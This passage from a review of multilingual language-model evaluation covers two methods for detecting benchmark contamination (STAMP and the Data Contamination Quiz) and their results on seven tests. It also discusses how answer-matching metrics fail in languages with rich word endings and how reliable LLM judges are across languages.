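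Later, the author measures a suspect model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is low when the model gives the text a high probability. For each question, the author calculates

d = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

A model that never trained on the test has no reason to favour the public version, so these differences should average about zero. A model that did train on it should give the public version lower perplexity, and the average should be negative. A paired t-test compares the average difference with its expected random variation:

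t = average of d / (standard deviation of d / √number of questions)

Rastogi and colleagues checked the method by adding four English tests, once each, to 6.7 billion tokens of training text. The method detected all four and gave no false positives on models that had not seen them.

Uppadhyay and colleagues had to adapt STAMP because the tests they wanted to check were already public and had no private versions. They had a large Qwen model write nine paraphrases of each question, measured how much better each model did on the original than on the paraphrases, and flagged each model-language pair whose gap was significant at the 5% level.

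Rastogi and colleagues warn against this comparison. Language models tend to give machine-written text a higher probability than text written by people, which would make the paraphrases look familiar and hide a leak. Watermarks have the opposite effect, because they make a paraphrase slightly less natural and could make the original look memorised. In the adapted version, the two effects may not cancel out.

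#### The Data Contamination Quiz

The second method, the Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ), tests whether a model can pick the original question out of a set of near-copies. GPT-4.1 first made four near-copies of each question by replacing words with synonyms. The tested model then chose between these four and a fifth option, "none of these". This first round shows whether the model favours certain positions, such as option A. In the second round, the original replaced a near-copy in a position the model had chosen too rarely. A model that still picks the original has probably seen it before. With five options, guessing gives a recognition rate of 20%.

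#### What the two methods found

The table shows the results for seven tests, along with what earlier studies found by other methods.

| Test | Released | Models flagged in earlier studies | STAMP: model–language pairs flagged (%) | DCQ: originals recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 2019 | 9 of 10 | 67.9 | 32.6 |
| FLORES (translation) | 2021 | 7 of 7 | 1.2 | – |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2022 | – | 45.5 | 30.9 |
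| AfriMGSM (mathematics, African languages) | 2024 | – | 21.0 | 18.4 |
| INCLUDE (local exams) | 2024 | – | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| MILU (Indian knowledge) | 2024 | – | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| Global MMLU | 2024 | – | 1.7 | 17.5 |

Both methods flag PAWS-X and MGSM, and earlier studies also found PAWS-X in most models, so the evidence against these two tests is fairly strong. Scores on them are a weak measure of ability, particularly for the models that STAMP flagged in most languages.

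The low figures are harder to interpret. A statistical test at the 5% level should flag about 5% of clean pairs by accident, but STAMP flagged only 3 of 308 on INCLUDE. Those three flags are not evidence of a leak, and a rate so far below 5% suggests that the adapted test rarely flags anything, even when there is a leak. STAMP also flagged three pairs on IndicParam, an Indian knowledge benchmark from November 2025, and in all three the model was released before the benchmark. Either the questions were already online or these were false alarms.

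Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that older and better-known tests are more likely to leak into training data. PAWS-X and MGSM fit that pattern, but FLORES doesn't. The newer tests also had less chance to leak, because four of the seven models came out by December 2024, within about a month of INCLUDE, MILU and Global MMLU.

Earlier studies found signs of FLORES contamination in all seven models they tested, while STAMP found them in 1.2% of model-language pairs. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that earlier methods look for overlap in wording, while STAMP looks for a gap caused by memorisation. The figures also count different things, since the earlier studies gave one result per model and STAMP gave one per model for each of up to 204 languages. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in both groups, tested positive in the earlier work and in 3 of 204 languages under STAMP. A model that had seen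 FLORES in a handful of languages could produce both results.

### Why a low reading may mean little

In the quiz, models recognised more originals in English than in other languages. The difference was largest on AfriMGSM, where they recognised 45.7% in English and an average of 15.3% in the other languages. Leakage of only the English questions could explain this gap, but the quiz also works less well in languages that GPT-4.1 handles badly. GPT-4.1's near-copies of the Amharic questions in AfriMGSM differed from the originals by only 5.8%, compared with 48.1% for the English questions in Global MMLU. If all five options are almost identical, even a model that has memorised the whole test will score about 20%.

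Paraphrasing errors can also raise the contamination estimate. If GPT-4.1 misspells a word or changes the meaning, a model may choose the original because it is the only well-written option. STAMP has a similar weakness because it needs faithful paraphrases, and its watermark may not work properly if the tokenizer splits a language's words into many fragments. A clean result in Wolof or Amharic could therefore mean that the detector works poorly in that language.

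Even the English figures are rough, because they can depend on the test name given in the quiz prompt. When the team presented the same 100 English mathematics questions once as "AfriMGSM" and once as "MGSM", recognition changed by 1 point for one model and by 23 points for Gemma 3 12B.

Uppadhyay and colleagues want researchers to validate each method in each language and to trust a result only when different methods agree. Following Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, researchers could validate a detector by deliberately leaking an Amharic test into a small model and checking whether the detector finds it. If it doesn't, a low reading on other models can't be trusted.

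### Marking answers in languages with many word endings

Even with clean questions, a program has to decide which answers are correct. Exact match and word-overlap scores such as ROUGE came out of research centred on English, where words change form little. If the reference answer is "in Moscow" and a model writes "Moscow", exact match gives a score of zero, but word overlap gives an F1 of 0.67. In Russian, the reference is *в Москве* and the answer is *Москва*. The noun's ending differs, so the two share no words and the correct answer scores zero on both metrics. This alone can put a Russian score well below an English one.

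The metric chrF compares short sequences of letters, so it penalizes small differences in word form less than whole-word matching does. *Москве* and *Москва*, two forms of "Moscow", share three of their four three-letter sequences, which gives an F1 of 0.75. But *известный* ("known") and *неизвестный* ("unknown") score 0.88, although they are opposites. Scoring is also difficult in languages without a settled spelling, where two correct answers may differ in almost every word.

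Many teams now use a language model as the judge instead. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the 2026 survey of model judges outside English, reports that model judges are better than these metrics at finding the answer in a long reply, but the evidence comes only from English. The survey recommends using a metric like chrF alongside the judge, partly to catch replies in the wrong variety of a language.

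### The language of the instructions

The question and the instructions in a prompt can be in different languages. Han and colleagues built MuBench with both local and English instructions because many models follow English instructions better. A published score for Swahili may therefore come from a test in which only the question was in Swahili. Such a score is fine for a developer who writes the instructions in English, but it overstates how well the model would work for someone who writes everything in Swahili.

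Judges can be even more sensitive to the language of their instructions. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four open-weight models mark texts in 27 languages on a scale of 1 to 5. The texts were mostly reference answers written by people. Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma's average mark by 0.83 and lowered Aya's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's marks fell by 2.16 points, more than half the scale. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so bad translations may explain part of the change, but they can't easily explain why one judge's marks rose and another's fell.

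Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, found that GPT-5-mini's marks barely changed, by less than 0.05, when a native speaker translated its instructions into Estonian. Some judges are evidently stable, but a team has to try the instructions in both languages to find out whether its own judge is.

### Do model judges agree with people?

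GPT-4 matched people's preferences in English more than 80% of the time in the study that made model judges popular. Few researchers have checked whether this holds in other languages. The survey of model judges found 33 papers that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings, and eight of these didn't compare the judge with people or with known answers. Others made the comparison where it was least needed, such as one team that built a judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but checked it against human ratings only in English.

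A reliable judge should at least give the same mark to the same content in different languages. According to the survey, Fu and Liu (2025) tested this in 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was worst in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

Agreement between language model judges and people varies widely in recent comparisons. Mehrabi and colleagues compared model and human scores for translations in African languages and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.46, depending on the judge and its instructions. Gemma had the highest correlation and Aya the lowest, both with translated instructions. Even 0.46 is too low to trust a judge's score for a single translation.

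*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) shows that the same model judge can agree closely with a human on one criterion and poorly on another. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator marked 1,238 Igbo answers on four criteria. Their weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as partial agreement, was 0.83 on one criterion and about 0.1 on two others. On one of those two, they gave the same mark 60% of the time, but the annotator gave nearly every answer a zero, averaging 0.05, while the judge averaged 0.57. When marks are this lopsided, a judge can reach high raw agreement without recognising the few good answers.

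Repeating a model judge's marking doesn't make it accurate. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model judge marked passages in AI-generated stories in five African languages. Its markings were consistent across three runs, with an average F1 of 0.78 between runs. But when compared with passages marked by people, under the strictest matching rule, its F1 was 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in Xhosa. Because its errors were consistent, averaging more runs would have made the results look more certain without correcting them.

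Results for Swahili are better. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a judge to decide whether English and Swahili answers meant the same thing, and the judge agreed with a native speaker 95% of the time. One of its mistakes was to equate *ni utoto tu* ("it is just childishness") with the milder English "they're still learning". The check relied on a single annotator, and Swahili is one of the better-resourced African languages, so the figure may not hold for Luo or Igbo.

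Researchers also cannot correct the marks by a fixed amount, because the errors differ in direction and size. The Igbo judge was too generous, but GPT-5.2 generally gave lower marks than native speakers did in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which tested language-teaching answers in ten African languages. The gap was larger in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic or Somali. Averages can hide such differences. With translated instructions, Mehrabi and colleagues' judges gave English and the low-resource languages average marks only 0.01 apart overall, but they marked English 0.21 higher in translation and 0.47 lower in mathematics.

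Ranking models may be easier than scoring them accurately. Chung and Freienthal had six models write customer-service conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian under identical settings, and GPT-5-mini scored them. Its grammar and fluency scores put the models in much the same order in all three languages. The average coherence scores in the paper's table do too, and Kendall's tau recalculated from them is above 0.8. However, the paper reports that the coherence rankings had almost nothing in common between some languages, with a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian. Unless the paper calculated tau from something other than these averages, the judge ranked coherence about as consistently as grammar.

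People don't agree perfectly either. Three native Estonian speakers marked 100 of the conversations, and their kappa was only 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency, so no judge could have matched all three closely. Chung and Freienthal recommend collecting about 100 expert marks in each language before using a judge for it. That is affordable for many languages but gives only a rough check. A judge that agrees with the experts on 80 of 100 answers could have a true agreement rate from about 72% to 88%.
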